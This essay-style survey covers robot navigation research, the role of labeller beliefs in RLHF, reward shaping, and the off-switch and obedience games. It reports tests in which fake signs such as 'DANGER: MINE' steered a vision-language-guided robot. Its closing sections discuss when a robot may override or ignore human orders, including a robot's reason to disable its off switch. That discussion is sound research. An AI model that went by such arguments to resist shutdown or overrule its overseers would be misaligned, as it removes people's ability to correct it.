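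In *Tele-Traversability*, a survey of remotely controlled robots, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) distinguish whether a robot can cross a piece of ground from whether its operator finds the crossing acceptable. The operator judges from a limited and often delayed view, so the operator's assessment can differ from the robot's in either direction. They propose measuring this disagreement and using it to decide when the system should explain itself, ask for intervention or transfer control. A robot running SABER could, for example, stop and report that the only way ahead crosses forbidden ground. But an operator's acceptance isn't the same as permission, since the operator may be willing to drive across someone else's flower bed.

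### A language model that judges the ground

SABER's engineers had to list the forbidden things in advance. *Bridging vision-language reasoning and learned control for legged navigation in the wild* (Miki, Schmid and colleagues, 2026) describes ROAM, which has no fixed list. Every ten seconds, an ANYmal robot sends its camera images over a mobile connection to a vision-language model. The model names the things in the scene and gives each three values: its risk, whether the robot may step on it, and whether it is a preferred place to walk.

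A second network, which runs about six times a second, estimates which of these names applies to each pixel. The software then calculates a value for the pixel:

value = Σ v_label × p_label,

where v_label is the value that the language model gave the label and p_label is the probability that the label applies. With risks of 0.1 for the path, 0.5 for grass and 1.0 for a lake, a pixel that is 60 per cent likely to be path, 30 per cent grass and 10 per cent lake has a risk of 0.31. The software adds these values to the robot's height map.

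Two policies trained in simulation use the map. The locomotion policy, which extends the 2022 controller, learned to avoid placing its feet on ground marked as not steppable. The navigation policy learned to avoid risky areas. To make it follow preferences too, the software represents the ground beside a preferred path as higher than it is. This works because the policy has already learned to deal with steps. If the robot has already left the path, the software removes the false step so that the robot can move freely.

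### Two hikes in the Alps

Miki and colleagues tested ROAM once on each of two Swiss hiking routes. The first, near Zermatt, was 10.1 kilometres long and descended 1,220 metres. The robot walked without human intervention 96.7 per cent of the time. On the second, a 2.38-kilometre route beside the Seealpsee lake, it did so 97.5 per cent of the time.

Operators had to intervene at two construction sites near Zermatt. At one, the language model identified a fence as high risk, but the second network failed to locate it properly and the robot walked into it. At the other, workers had moved the path 10 to 20 metres to one side. The software couldn't distinguish the new path from the rocks around it, and the robot headed towards a cliff. At the Seealpsee, operators intervened once at the shallow edge of the lake and once on a slippery slope, both times as a precaution, and they carried the robot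 over a narrow gate.

The team attributes the intervention at the gate to the robot's shape and the other four to errors in locating things in the image. None was due to a wrong judgement by the language model or a failure of the walking controller. The high percentages need careful interpretation because they are based on time, which gives very little weight to a few seconds of help that can prevent the loss of the robot. People had also chosen where to go, as in the tests of wheeled and legged robots on familiar routes. The user picked waypoints on a satellite image, and a route planner joined them using mapped hiking paths.

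### Private pastures

The Seealpsee route passed farmers' pastures that the robot could have crossed safely. The robot stayed on the trail, which Miki and colleagues count as respect for a social norm. This is the clearest case on either hike of ground the robot could walk on but shouldn't.

The hike doesn't show that the system recognized the pastures as private. The planned route followed the trail, and the language model's prompt included an instruction to favour established paths. The labels the team reports from the hike are mostly for physical things, such as grass, trees, water and animals, and the model rated the vegetation beside the trail as medium to high risk. The robot could have stayed off the pastures because the system treated grass as risky.

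A single risk value can't show whether ground is dangerous or private. The cost map with one number for the hay has the same fault. ROAM's separate value for preferred ground could record the farmer's wish, but only as a preference. The robot occasionally walked across grass on these hikes because grass counted as not preferred rather than forbidden.

### Judging a scene and drawing a path

The team also tested whether a language model could plan the path directly, without the separate mapping and planning software. People marked the safe and preferred areas in 30 photographs. The team dropped three because one method produced no output for them. For the other 27, the team gave ROAM's labels and risks to a standard path planner instead of the robot's navigation policy. The table shows how much of each method's total path length fell in the marked areas.

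| Method | In safe areas | In preferred areas | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model labels the scene, planner draws the path | 99.1% | 86.8% | 27 of 27 |
| Straight line to the goal | 90.0% | 55.0% | 27 of 27 |
| Model selects points along sketched paths, with help from ROAM's map | 88.0% | 51.9% | 3 of 27 |
| Model writes image coordinates, safer of two versions | 71.4% | 39.8% | 5 of 27 |

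A straight line was safer than any path the model drew itself. This supports ROAM's division of labour, in which the language model identifies the things in a scene and specifies how to treat them, and other software locates them. But this test, like the image tests of Wild Visual Navigation, measures agreement with human judgement.

### Signs that were false

A robot's camera can sometimes pick up written signs that show where it is allowed to walk. On a course at a Zurich university campus, the team put up a construction sign directing walkers off the path. The language model changed the gravel from preferred to high risk, and the robot took a detour over the grass. It returned to the gravel at a second sign marking the end of the works. A robot using a planner based only on geometry walked straight into the construction site.

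Other signs changed where the robot stepped. When the team laid wooden pallets across grass, the robot walked on both. With a "do not step here" sign on the pallets, it walked only on the grass. The team then moved that sign to the grass and added a second one, "DANGER: MINE". There was no mine, but the robot stepped only on the pallets. In another test, it avoided harmless metal cans beside a sign that warned they were explosive.

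The robot obeyed the signs partly because the prompt told the model to follow any sign in the image. "Do not step here" is a prohibition, which can't be true or false, so its authority depends on whether the person who put it there had the right to. "Danger: mine" is a factual claim, and the robot could reasonably estimate how likely it is to be true. ROAM doesn't separately estimate who wrote a sign or whether it is accurate.

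Obeying a warning that is almost certainly false can still be sensible. Suppose one such sign in a thousand is true, and a mine would destroy a robot worth 100,000 euros. Crossing the grass then carries an expected loss of 100 euros, while using the pallets costs nothing. The robot also can't safely test the claim by stepping on the grass. The case for obeying is weaker if the sign blocks the only route to a sick animal, or if pranksters learn that they can stop a delivery robot with a cardboard sign.

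A robot should be much more cautious about signs that make ground seem safer. The "end road work" sign caused the model to lower its risk estimate for the gravel. A false sign saying that a frozen pond was safe could lead the robot onto thin ice in the same way. ROAM's walking policy offers some protection against obstacles with a visible shape, such as stairs that are too high, but a pond looks flat. A simple precaution would be to let an unverified sign raise the risk estimate but not lower it below what the robot's other evidence supports.

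The team's benchmark for signs doesn't test this kind of caution. It has 12 images and scores from 0 to 1 how closely a model's risk map matches a target map. The target maps evidently treat obedience as correct, so a model that sensibly doubted the mine would score lower. The best model in the first round scored 0.912. Some smaller models could read a sign but didn't connect it to the right object, and one of them scored 0.416. In a later test with a newer model, removing the explicit instructions and leaving only words such as "danger" lowered the score from 0.904 to 0.841.

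### No word from the feet

ROAM's language model also gets no information from physical contact, such as slips, sinking or effort. It receives images, a written description of the robot and its own recent notes. Miki and colleagues list thin ice, deep mud and loose gravel as ground whose risks are hard to judge by sight. The walking policy can react when a foot sinks in mud, much as the 2022 controller corrected its map on the foam block. But the language model gets no report of the sinking, so ten seconds later it can label the same mud as low risk again.

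Sixty easy crossings of the farmer's strip wouldn't change the model's rating of tall grass either. The team's hiking trials used an early model, GPT-4 with vision, which OpenAI has since withdrawn. A better model might rate the grass better at first, but it would still lack the robot's record of crossing it.

A test on stairs shows why that record matters. The team gave three generations of Google's Gemini models 27 photographs of stairs and told them the robot couldn't climb steps above a certain height. With a limit of 10 centimetres, which every staircase exceeded, the two newer models ruled out all of them. With a limit of 15 centimetres, even the newest model wrongly allowed a step of 15.5 centimetres. The two newer models misjudged heights by only about 0.7 centimetres on average, which is still enough to cause errors near the limit. ROAM therefore leaves these decisions to policies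 that learned the robot's physical limits in simulation.

Engineers could give the language model a summary of recent slips and falls, as some kitchen-robot planners already do with failed grasps. In ROAM, they would first have to change what the model's answers mean. The prompt tells it to mark water, cliffs and walls as not steppable, and adds that "places to be avoided should be unsteppable", so the same value covers ground that can't support the robot and ground that people have put off limits. If a successful step were enough to raise that value, the robot could put one foot on the forbidden pallet by accident, find that the wood was solid, and then treat the pallet as steppable despite the sign.

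## Preference labels based on wrong beliefs about the agent

ROAM used the same value for ground that can't support the robot and ground that people have put off limits. Human comparisons of robot behaviour can also mix the two, since a labeller may reject the grass route because they want to protect the hay or because they expect the robot to get stuck. A label goes into the reward and affects everything the robot learns from that reward, whereas a robot can obey or refuse a direct order on the spot, and a correction during training applies to a particular moment.

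In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) argue that people judge a behaviour partly by what they think the agent can do. They model the resulting preference labels mathematically, work out how much harm a wrong belief can do, and test whether beliefs affect the labels people give.

### Three models of a choice

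They compare three models of how people choose between two clips. All three use the same formula that reward models use for comparisons, and they differ only in how they score a clip:

| Model | Score of a clip |
|---|---|
| Return-based | Σ γᵗ r_t |
| Regret-based | Σ γᵗ A\*(s_t, a_t) |
| Belief-based | Σ γᵗ A^belief(s_t, a_t) |

The return-based model adds up the rewards in the clip, while the other two add up advantages. An action's advantage is how much better it is than what a policy would do on average in the same state. For A\*, that policy is the best possible one, and for A^belief it is the policy the labeller expects the agent to have after training.

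Most research uses the return-based model, which ignores whatever happens after a clip ends. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give the example of a car near a brick wall. In one clip the car speeds towards the wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In the other the car avoids a crash and only gets scraped. The first clip has the higher return because the scrape carries a penalty, though most people would presumably prefer the second. The regret-based model also ranks the second clip higher, and it predicted people's choices better in a grid-world study. The return-based model remains appealing partly because it makes learning a reward simpler, according to *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025).

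Knox and colleagues acknowledge that the regret-based model assumes people can recognize optimal behaviour. The model also scores each action as if the agent will behave optimally afterwards. Dandekar and colleagues replace this second assumption.

### The cliff road

The main example is a car that can reach its destination by a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. Suppose the cliff road takes 10 minutes and the inland road takes 20. The car loses one point for each minute and 500 points if it goes over the edge. If the chance of going over is p, the expected score is about −10 − 500p on the cliff road and −20 on the inland road. The cliff road is therefore better only if p is below 2 per cent.

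A labeller sees two one-minute clips, each showing the car turning onto a different road. Both clips have a return of −1, so the return-based model predicts that the labeller is equally likely to choose either. The regret-based model assumes a perfect driver, for whom the cliff road is 10 points better, so it predicts that the labeller will almost certainly choose the clip of the cliff road.

In the belief-based model, the answer depends on how often the labeller expects this car to go over the edge. At 5 per cent of trips, the cliff road is worth −35 to them and they choose the inland road. At 1 per cent, it is worth −15 and they choose the cliff road.

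Suppose the true figure is 5 per cent but the labeller believes it is 1 per cent. The car learns to take the cliff road and loses an average of 15 points per trip. If the labeller makes the opposite mistake, the car takes the inland road unnecessarily and loses 5 points. In both cases the labeller wants a quick trip without a crash and is wrong only about the car.

### What a wrong belief can cost

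Dandekar and colleagues measure the labeller's belief against an ideal one. The ideal is the belief whose labels would lead to the best policy that training can produce from the available clips, which may be well short of perfect driving. They call the gap between the two beliefs about the value of an action in a given state the agent-labeller disagreement, δ. If the labeller is wrong about one such state-action pair, the expected return J of the trained policy satisfies

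J_trained ≥ J_best − δ / (1 − γ).

The worst case is an agent that faces the same decision at every step and loses δ each time. With discounting, its total loss is δ + γδ + γ²δ + …, which equals δ / (1 − γ). This is 10δ if γ is 0.9 and 100δ if γ is 0.99. If the labeller is wrong about several pairs, the bound uses the largest error. A tighter bound weights each error by how often the agent visits the state, so an error in a rarely visited state adds little to it.

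A labeller who expects perfect driving overrates the cliff turn by 25 points, and the car loses 15 points per trip. A labeller who expects a 3 per cent risk overrates the turn by 10 points but still chooses the inland road, so the car loses no points.

The proof assumes that each clip shows a single action, that the labeller always picks the higher-scoring clip, and that training follows every label. Dandekar and colleagues extend the result to labellers who sometimes pick the lower-scoring clip. The proof also assumes that the policy is a table with a separate entry for each state. In a neural network, a wrong label about one state can change behaviour in others, and Dandekar and colleagues leave that case to future work.

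The last step of the proof also assumes that the ideal belief gives the true value of each action under the best trained policy, which the paper's definition doesn't guarantee. The bound is therefore more useful for understanding when wrong beliefs matter than for calculating a loss. Dandekar and colleagues don't suggest estimating the ideal belief in practice.

### Labels for a clumsy agent

They then simulated an agent with limited ability in a grid of 49 squares, with one goal worth 200 points and two cliff squares that each deducted 200. The agent moved randomly a fixed share of the time. Simulated labellers made a correct or incorrect assumption about that share, and the agent learned from their preferences. The table shows its average return.

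| Labeller assumes | Agent never random | 10% random | 30% random | 50% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never random | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% random | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% random | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% random | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

Labels based on the correct assumption about the agent gave the highest return in three of the four columns. Labellers who overestimated a clumsy agent taught it to walk beside the cliff, and it often fell off.

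But several results don't fit the pattern. The agent that moved at random 10 per cent of the time did best with labellers who assumed it never did, and less than half as well with those who correctly assumed 10 per cent. For the two agents that moved at random most often, assuming 10 per cent was worse than assuming none, although it was closer to the truth. The agent that never moved at random did twice as well with labellers who assumed the highest rate as with those who assumed 30 per cent. For the agent that moved at random 30 per cent of the time, the correct assumption beat assuming none by only 0.37 points, and the confidence intervals overlap.

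The experiment supports the claim that labellers shouldn't always assume the agent is perfect, but it doesn't show that a smaller error always does less harm.

### Good and bad driving videos

Dandekar and colleagues tested whether beliefs about the agent affect real labels by showing people clips from a driving simulator. One group first watched a video of the car obeying the law and overtaking safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, all showing legal driving. In each pair, one clip showed a faster maneuver, such as overtaking a slow driver instead of staying behind, that was riskier if the car made a mistake.

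The team collected data from 259 people, of whom 146 passed the quality checks. It then removed eight at random, which left 138 people in three equal groups. The analysis averaged each person's answers, using only those given with extremely high confidence.

People who had seen the crash chose the cautious clips more than those who had seen the safe driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. Ignoring ties, a random person from the crash group gave more cautious answers than a random person from the safe group about two times in three. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video (p = 0.229 for the crash group and 0.847 for the safe group), but with 46 people per group, the study could easily have missed a small difference. It therefore shows that two opposite videos can lead people to give different labels, but not that labellers usually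 expect too much or too little of the agent.

A crash video could also make people more cautious about driving in general, without changing their opinion of this car. The team asked the primed participants which skills the car still needed, and GPT-4 rated the crash group's answers lower for safety. This is some evidence that the group's beliefs about the car had changed, though people who have just watched a crash would probably mention safety anyway. The team didn't train a car on these labels, so the study doesn't show how much worse it would have driven.

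### Correcting the belief before the label

Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling labellers about the agent's known limitations and showing them its current behaviour between rounds of labelling, rather than discarding labels from people with wrong beliefs. Labellers can then use the agent's experience to correct their beliefs before those beliefs affect the labels, and they still decide what matters. The farmer could watch some of the sixty crossings and then compare the grass and gravel routes again. If they still chose gravel, the hay would be a more likely reason.

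Such recordings can also be used to manipulate people, for example by leaving out the failures, so Dandekar and colleagues recommend a representative sample. Even that could mislead labellers early in training, because their labels should reflect what the robot will be able to do later. If they see a half-trained robot stumble in the grass, they may steer it towards gravel, and it will then get little practice on grass.

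*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) instead leaves the labels unchanged and uses a model of the labeller's beliefs to infer what they value. But its analysis assumes that engineers already know everything about how the labeller gives feedback except the labeller's values. In the farmer example, they would need to know how likely the farmer thinks the robot is to get stuck, and asking the farmer would be simpler.

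### Adding human and environment rewards

If the labels already exist and nobody can ask the labellers again, engineers have to combine them with other evidence. The simplest way is to add the two rewards:

r_total = r_env + λ r_human.

The environment reward, r_env, comes from a rule that engineers write, such as points for reaching the goal and penalties for collisions. The human reward, r_human, comes from a model trained on labels and is weighted by λ. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a simulated off-road robot with 350 human comparisons. Labellers could also tag their reasons, such as safe clearance or a shorter path.

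With λ at 0.2, the robot reached the goal without a collision in 77.5 per cent of runs, compared with 67.5 per cent for the environment reward alone. People's choices between clips evidently didn't produce this gain on their own, because when the team trained the human reward only on those choices, success was 66.7 per cent with λ at 0.1 and 65.0 per cent at 0.2. Three people who compared the routes without knowing which method produced them also gave this version the lowest scores, 33.1 and 23.1 per cent.

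Adding the reason tags raised these scores to 65.4 and 66.6 per cent. But a penalty on large or rapidly changing rewards raised them to 68.3 and 81.8 per cent without any tags. Much of the improvement may have come from smoothing a noisy reward rather than from information about people's reasons.

The main danger is that λ gives a mistaken belief and a real wish the same weight. Suppose the grass route earns 0.4 points more in environment reward because it's faster, but the human reward model scores it 3 points lower. With λ at 0.1, crossing the grass loses the robot 0.3 points, so it takes that route. With λ at 0.2, it would lose 0.6, so it takes the gravel. The labels look the same whether people wrongly think the robot will get stuck or want the hay left standing, but 0.1 is the better weight in the first case and 0.2 in the second.

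Tags such as "it would get stuck" and "it damages the hay" could separate labels based on a forecast about the agent from labels based on what the person wants. But Nayak and colleagues only train the model to predict the tags, so both kinds of label still count equally.

### Trusting, ignoring or reversing a labeller

TriTrust, a method from Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *TRUST, DON'T TRUST, OR FLIP*, gives each labeller a separate weight. Labeller k prefers clip A to clip B with probability

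1 / (1 + e^−α_k(R_A − R_B)),

where R is a reward that all the labellers share and α_k is the trust in labeller k. A positive trust score means that the software follows the person's labels. A score near zero means that it mostly ignores them, and a negative score means that it reverses them. If someone consistently picks the worse clip, the opposite of their answer is useful information.

The software learns the reward and the trust scores at the same time. Labellers who agree with the current reward gain trust, and those who consistently disagree lose it until their score turns negative. But flipping the sign of the reward and of every trust score leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, so the labels alone aren't enough to tell which version is right. Hosseini and colleagues therefore start with equal trust and zero reward for everything. The first update is then roughly a majority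 vote, and later updates reinforce the result.

The tests used only simulated labellers. With three reliable labellers and one who tended to prefer the worse clip, TriTrust learned a reward pointing the right way in all 200 runs. It did so in only 36 per cent of runs when it started from a large random reward. In a simulated robot task with the same mix of labellers, it reached about 85 per cent success, while a method that treated all labellers as equally reliable stayed near zero.

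With one reliable labeller and three reversed ones, TriTrust never learned the right reward. It treated the three as reliable and reversed the reliable one's labels. In tests with ten labellers, it succeeded about 99 per cent of the time when the reliable ones outnumbered the reversed ones, but only about as often as chance when the numbers were equal. More labels from the same people wouldn't solve this, because those people would repeat the same error.

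Most labellers may be wrong about a robot if their beliefs come from the same source. For example, three farmers may have owned the same kind of wheeled machine, which got stuck in grass, while a fourth has watched the new robot cross it. The three are wrong only about grass, so all four agree on most other clips and the software gives each of them positive trust. If it trusts them equally and they label similar grass clips, 75 per cent of the labels favour gravel over grass. The reward model then learns to score grass ln 3, or about 1.1 points, below gravel. The gap widens if the software trusts the fourth farmer less for disagreeing.

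Each labeller can have a different set of clips, so the fourth farmer could do even worse if hers mostly show grass. Her trust score could then turn negative, and the software would treat her correct judgement that the robot can cross as evidence that it can't. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that a single score doesn't capture expertise that varies by subject.

They suggest that future work use outside evidence to decide the direction of the reward. The robot's record could settle disagreements about predictions by showing which farmer was right about the grass. But it couldn't settle a disagreement about whether to protect the hay. If one farmer wants the hay protected and three don't care, the one in the minority isn't mistaken, and reversing her labels would make the robot favour what she objects to.

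### Using labels as hints

Potential-based reward shaping lets labels guide learning without changing the goal. Engineers train a potential function Φ(s), which estimates how promising each state is. They then add

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the original reward whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′. The agent gains points for reaching a more promising state and loses them for going back.

These extra points add up to the same total over a complete trip, whichever route the robot takes. Suppose γ is 1 and the potential is 0.5 at the start, 0.1 in the grass, 0.8 on the gravel and 0 at the destination. The grass route earns −0.4 and then −0.1, a total of −0.5. The gravel route earns +0.3 and then −0.8, which is also −0.5. A labeller who wrongly considers the grass hopeless can make the robot try the gravel first, but can't change which route has the higher total reward. This guarantee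 requires a potential of zero in every final state.

In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) tested the method on simulated robot arms. Small vision-language models, rather than people, compared the images, and their accuracy ranged from 48 to 75 per cent across seven tasks. The original reward was one point for each time step the object was in its goal position.

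For a door-opening task, Müller and Kudenko replaced the model with a simulated labeller whose accuracy they could set. When every label was wrong, the arm learned more slowly at first than it did without labels, but it still learned to open the door and eventually did better than the unlabelled version, possibly because the wrong labels made it explore more. In a separate comparison, adding a reward learned from labels directly to the original reward interfered with learning in three of five tasks. That method resembles a weighted sum, in which wrong labels can change the goal.

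The guarantee covers which policies are best, but it doesn't ensure that the agent will find one of them in limited training time. If wrong hints keep the robot off the grass until training ends, it may never discover the shorter route.

A more serious danger is that shaping preserves the original reward even when it is incomplete. If that reward counts only travel time and getting stuck, the robot can eventually overcome the farmer's false belief about the grass, but it will also learn to disregard the farmer's wish to save the hay unless engineers include the hay in the original reward. Shaping therefore suits labels that are mostly predictions about how to reach an agreed goal, and is a poor way to find out what people want.

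### What instruments measure better

Engineers can avoid some wrong labels by not asking people to judge things that sensors can measure, and there are several examples in work on walking robots. Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025) note in *DAPPER* that people may be unable to choose between two recordings that are equally good or equally bad, so the pair yields no label. They trained a network to predict which pairs people can tell apart.

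Some qualities are also hard to see. *MAPL* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) notes that vision-language models struggle to judge whether a robot is precisely following a speed command, especially from single frames, which show little about motion. Even people watching a video would probably have trouble telling 0.9 metres per second from 1.0. The robot can calculate its speed error from its own sensors.

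MAPL avoids images altogether. It gives a language model, GPT-5-mini, logged numbers from two runs of a simulated four-legged robot and asks which run is better. Chen and colleagues checked its answers against an expert's reward formula on 100 pairs:

| Type of question | Overall | Speed | Stability | Smoothness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overall judgement | 63% | – | – | – |
| Three judgements in one prompt | – | 67% | 67% | 98% |
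| Separate prompts, asked several times | – | 88% | 76% | 98% |

No person watched a video in this test, so the figures don't measure how reliable human observers are. But they suggest that a single overall verdict is unreliable even when the labeller has the right measurements. Smoothness was easy to judge because the prompt already contained the total change in the robot's movements and a record of its stumbles. To judge stability, the model had to weigh body height, bouncing and rocking against one another. The expert's formula calculates all three qualities directly from the measurements, so using a labeller here adds little and may introduce errors.

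Someone still has to weight these qualities. Chen and colleagues did so by hand, using 1.5 for speed, 1.0 for stability and 0.1 for smoothness on flat ground, and raising the smoothness weight to 0.25 on stairs. Like potential-based shaping, MAPL rewards changes in its learned score, but it has no separate environment reward. The labels therefore define the goal, and wrong labels can change it.

Energy use is also hard to judge by eye. In *GaitSpan* (2026), a humanoid robot that learned from human movements had a natural-looking gait but used more energy than the paper's method at most of the tested speeds. A labeller who preferred the natural gait could be choosing the less efficient one without knowing it. Contact forces are hard to see too. *TaRL* (2026) notes that rewards learned from images largely miss grip stability and applied force, and learns a reward from touch instead.

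*PROMO* (2026) lets users set the priorities and measures the results. When users prioritised efficiency, a four-legged robot used 11 to 30 per cent less energy per metre than with balanced priorities. When they prioritised tracking, it stayed closer to its intended position, but its movements became less smooth. Users can look at such figures before deciding whether the trade-off is worthwhile.

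For some goals, the observer's opinion is the only standard. In *Efficiently Generating Expressive Quadruped Behaviors via Language-Guided Preference Learning*, Clark, Hejna and Sadigh (2025) used rankings to teach a small four-legged robot to look happy, sad, scared, angry or excited. Eleven people then watched videos and preferred the method's gaits to those of competing methods about 76 per cent of the time. The robot's sensors could show that the happy gait uses more energy than an ordinary walk, but not whether it looks happy or whether the robot's owner minds the extra charging.

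## A mathematical model of when a robot should obey

Unlike a preference label, an order or a veto reaches the robot in the middle of a job, and the robot has to decide whether to obey using the evidence it has at that moment. Researchers have studied this choice with small mathematical games in which the robot's only aim is to do what is best for the human, but it isn't sure what that is. It therefore overrides the human only when it expects its own decision to turn out better for them.

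### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a robot three choices. It can carry out an action without asking, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The action is worth U to the human, and switching off is worth 0. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it.

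Suppose the robot proposes to cut across the farmer's grass. In this invented example, the crossing is worth +2 to the farmer with probability p and −3 otherwise. The farmer errs at rate e, blocking a good crossing or allowing a bad one with that probability. The robot's choices are then worth:

- acting alone: 2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3
- doing nothing: 0
- deferring: 2p(1 − e) − 3(1 − p)e = 2p − (3 − p)e

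At p = 0.6, acting alone is worth 5 × 0.6 − 3 = 0, the same as doing nothing. Deferring is worth 1.2 − 2.4e, so it is better than either if e is below 0.5. At p = 0.95, acting alone is worth 1.75 and deferring is worth 1.9 − 2.05e, so deferring is better only if e is below 0.15 / 2.05, or about 0.073.

| Robot's confidence | Act alone | Defer, e = 0 | Defer, e = 0.05 | Defer, e = 0.1 | Defer, e = 0.5 |
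|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.6 | 0 | 1.20 | 1.08 | 0.96 | 0 |
| p = 0.95 | 1.75 | 1.90 | 1.80 | 1.70 | 0.88 |

The farmer's tolerable error rate drops so far because a veto helps only when the crossing is bad. At p = 0.95, a perfect veto prevents an average loss of 0.05 × 3 = 0.15, and a few wrongly blocked crossings cancel that benefit.

If the human never errs, deferring can't lose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that its gain over the better of the other two choices is

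min{E[U | U > 0] P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] P(U < 0)}.

In the example, the gain is the smaller of 2p and 3(1 − p), so it is 1.2 at p = 0.6 and 0.15 at p = 0.95. The gain is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, however confident it is.

The robot's confidence can rise for good or bad reasons. Suppose p = 0.6 is the product of two separate estimates, an 80 per cent chance that the robot will get across and a 75 per cent chance that the farmer doesn't mind about the hay. More crossings can raise the first figure towards 100 per cent, but they don't change the second, so p can't rise above 0.75. At p = 0.75, deferring is still best if the farmer errs less than a third of the time.

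### Humans who make mistakes

People are less likely to make a mistake when a lot is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore also model a *noisily rational* human, who allows the action with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)).

This is the same curve that reward models use for comparisons, and β measures how unreliable the person is. With β at 1, the farmer blocks a good crossing 12 per cent of the time and allows a bad one 5 per cent of the time. A robot with p = 0.95 would then do slightly better by acting alone (1.75 against 1.67). With β at 0.5, both error rates fall below 2 per cent and deferring is better again (1.87 against 1.75).

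If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from deferring is

σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C).

Here C is the event that the human reverses the robot's best guess. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if those reversals were random. In the first term, π′ is how quickly the human's approval rises with the value of the action. The robot therefore does better to defer when it is unsure and the human can tell good actions from bad ones. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any pattern of belief and human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

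For example, a self-driving car shouldn't defer to an unaccompanied toddler it is taking to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

In simulations with a population of customers, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty about what people want matched the evidence. Making it extremely uncertain, as a designer might do to try to guarantee deference, made it less useful. The loss in value from excess uncertainty grew with the number of actions the robot had to choose from.

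In the game, the robot can also learn about U only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source of information might have reason to disable its off switch, collect that information and then decide for itself. A walking robot's own experience is such a source, at least for the part of U that depends on whether the robot gets stuck.

### Misleading answers

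In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) objects that the game can't deliver the guarantee its supporters want. In Neth's example, an assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 90, so booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Alice's answer is always right, asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, because there is a 90 per cent chance that she wants the hotel and its average value is then 45.

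Now suppose that Alice's answer is misleading with probability ε, because Rob mishears her or she is deceiving herself. Asking is worth

0.9(1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε,

so it's worse than booking outright once ε exceeds about 1.2 per cent. The more confident Rob is to begin with, the smaller the error rate that ends deference.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already shown that a robot may override an unreliable human, so this isn't a flaw in their mathematics. Neth's more damaging point is that once the human's answers can mislead, deference depends on the robot's prior, the beliefs it starts with. The game is attractive because designers find it hard to write down the right reward function, and a robot that always deferred would be safe without one. But getting the prior right is no easier. If Rob starts out wrongly sure that Alice wants the hotel, Rob will treat her refusal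 as a probable mistake.

Neth also separates deferring from learning. Under the usual assumptions, an agent can't expect to lose by listening to an answer it remains free to ignore, but an agent that defers gives up that freedom. With ε at 2 per cent, listening is worth 40 to Rob, the same as not asking, because Rob would book the hotel whatever Alice said. A robot can therefore be willing to listen to the farmer without intending to stay off the grass.

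Neth notes that an agent designed to give extra weight to the worst case can even prefer to avoid information, because it might be misleading.

### Learning from a series of orders

The off-switch game contains a single decision. In a longer working relationship, the robot can learn from every order it has received. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, call their version a supervision POMDP, short for partially observable Markov decision process. At each step the human orders an action, and the robot decides what to do. The reward depends on features of the action, such as the minutes it takes and the metres of hay it flattens:

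R(s, a) = θ₁φ₁(s, a) + … + θ_dφ_d(s, a).

The features φ are measurements, and the weights θ are how much the human cares about each. The human knows the weights, while the robot has to infer them from orders. In state s, a noisily rational human gives order o with probability

P(o | s, θ) = e^(R(s, o)/β) / Σ_a e^(R(s, a)/β).

When β is 2 and there are two routes, the human orders the worse one 38 per cent of the time if it is worse by 1 point and 12 per cent if it is worse by 4. To keep the analysis simple, Milli and colleagues assume that the robot's action doesn't affect the next state, so the robot never has a reason to experiment.

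They compare robots on two measures. *Obedience* is the probability that the robot's action matches the order:

O_n = P(a_n = o_n).

The *autonomy advantage* is the extra reward that the robot earns on average over carrying out the order:

Δ_n = E[R(s_n, a_n) − R(s_n, o_n)].

A robot that always obeys has an autonomy advantage of zero, so a robot must sometimes disobey to have a positive one. The autonomy advantage is different from the advantage in reinforcement learning.

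The best possible robot starts with correct beliefs, updates them after every order and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Its advantage is never negative at any step, because it sees the order before choosing and can always take the ordered action. It picks a different action only if it expects that action to be better. With a correct model, its expectations are right on average, though it can still be wrong about a particular order.

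Milli and colleagues also prove that this robot always obeys if and only if the human is perfectly rational. A perfectly rational person's order identifies the best action, so the robot can't improve on it. If the person makes mistakes, the robot eventually learns the weights well enough to recognize some of those mistakes. For example, a farmer who usually prefers short routes unless there is hay in the way might order the robot to take the long way around a bare field. The robot could reasonably treat that order as a mistake.

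As the robot receives more orders, the advantage approaches the largest possible gain from correcting the human, and obedience falls towards the share of orders that were already the best choice. The same holds for simpler robots, as long as their estimate of the weights eventually becomes correct.

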